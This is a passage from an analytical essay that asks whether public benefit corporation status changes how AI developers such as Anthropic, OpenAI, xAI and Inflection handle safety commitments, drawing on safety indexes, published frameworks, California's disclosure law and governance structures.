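Outside pressure explains much of what these companies have in common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause, and by 2026 all four had dropped earlier bans on military use. OpenAI and Google also appear similar in their lobbying, since the Future of Life Institute found both more hostile to safety regulation than Anthropic.

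New laws may narrow the remaining differences in what developers commit to in writing. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. The fines might improve compliance, but they also give any company, whatever its charter, a reason to promise less.

Anthropic's lead on both scorecards is harder to explain this way, and so is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, since xAI responded to the same customer very differently. The founders are a better explanation. Anthropic's founders published a safety policy in September 2023, when no law required one.

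Inflection is a rough test of how the PBC form affects a company after the founders who chose it have left. It was still a PBC when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, shortly after most of its staff had left for Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues list it as one of six signatories that never published the framework they had promised. The public benefit in its charter was not enough to make it write one, though it had become a much smaller company with less reason to do so.

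xAI's history points the same way. It fell from fourth to seventh in the index between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, about two years after it gave up its benefit status, so the timing does not suggest that losing the status caused the fall. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still telling a court in May 2025 that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. It apparently valued the label for longer than it kept the duty.

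The best evidence that legal structure has an effect is the power that Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committee hold over some safety decisions. By contrast, the index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. But the powers at Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the companies' controllers, and a PBC without a controller would not have them.

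Defenders of the form could argue that its main effect goes unrecorded, because directors who know that the safe harbour protects them may approve a costly pause without a long argument. That is plausible, but the business judgment rule would have protected an ordinary board in most of the same decisions. None of the 2026 decisions is known to have depended on the extra protection that the safe harbour provides.

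### What six companies can show

Six developers are too few to measure the average effect of PBC status. If it raised a company's framework score by five points, differences in the companies' founders, size and products would hide the increase. The two PBCs are also not fully independent cases, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and may have taken its habits with them. Both have a controller, so neither scorecard includes a PBC that relies on its charter alone.

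The companies that changed legal form do not settle whether PBCs behave differently. OpenAI became a PBC after years of management by a nonprofit, so its conversion cannot show what happens when an ordinary corporation adopts a public purpose. Its index grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but both appeared after the conversion. xAI gave up its PBC status before the institute published its first index, so it has no grade from its time as a PBC.

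Single cases can still disprove general claims. Events in February 2026 showed that a PBC charter and a trust together do not guarantee that a company will keep an expensive promise. In the same month, Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, which showed that a developer with investors does not always take the money.
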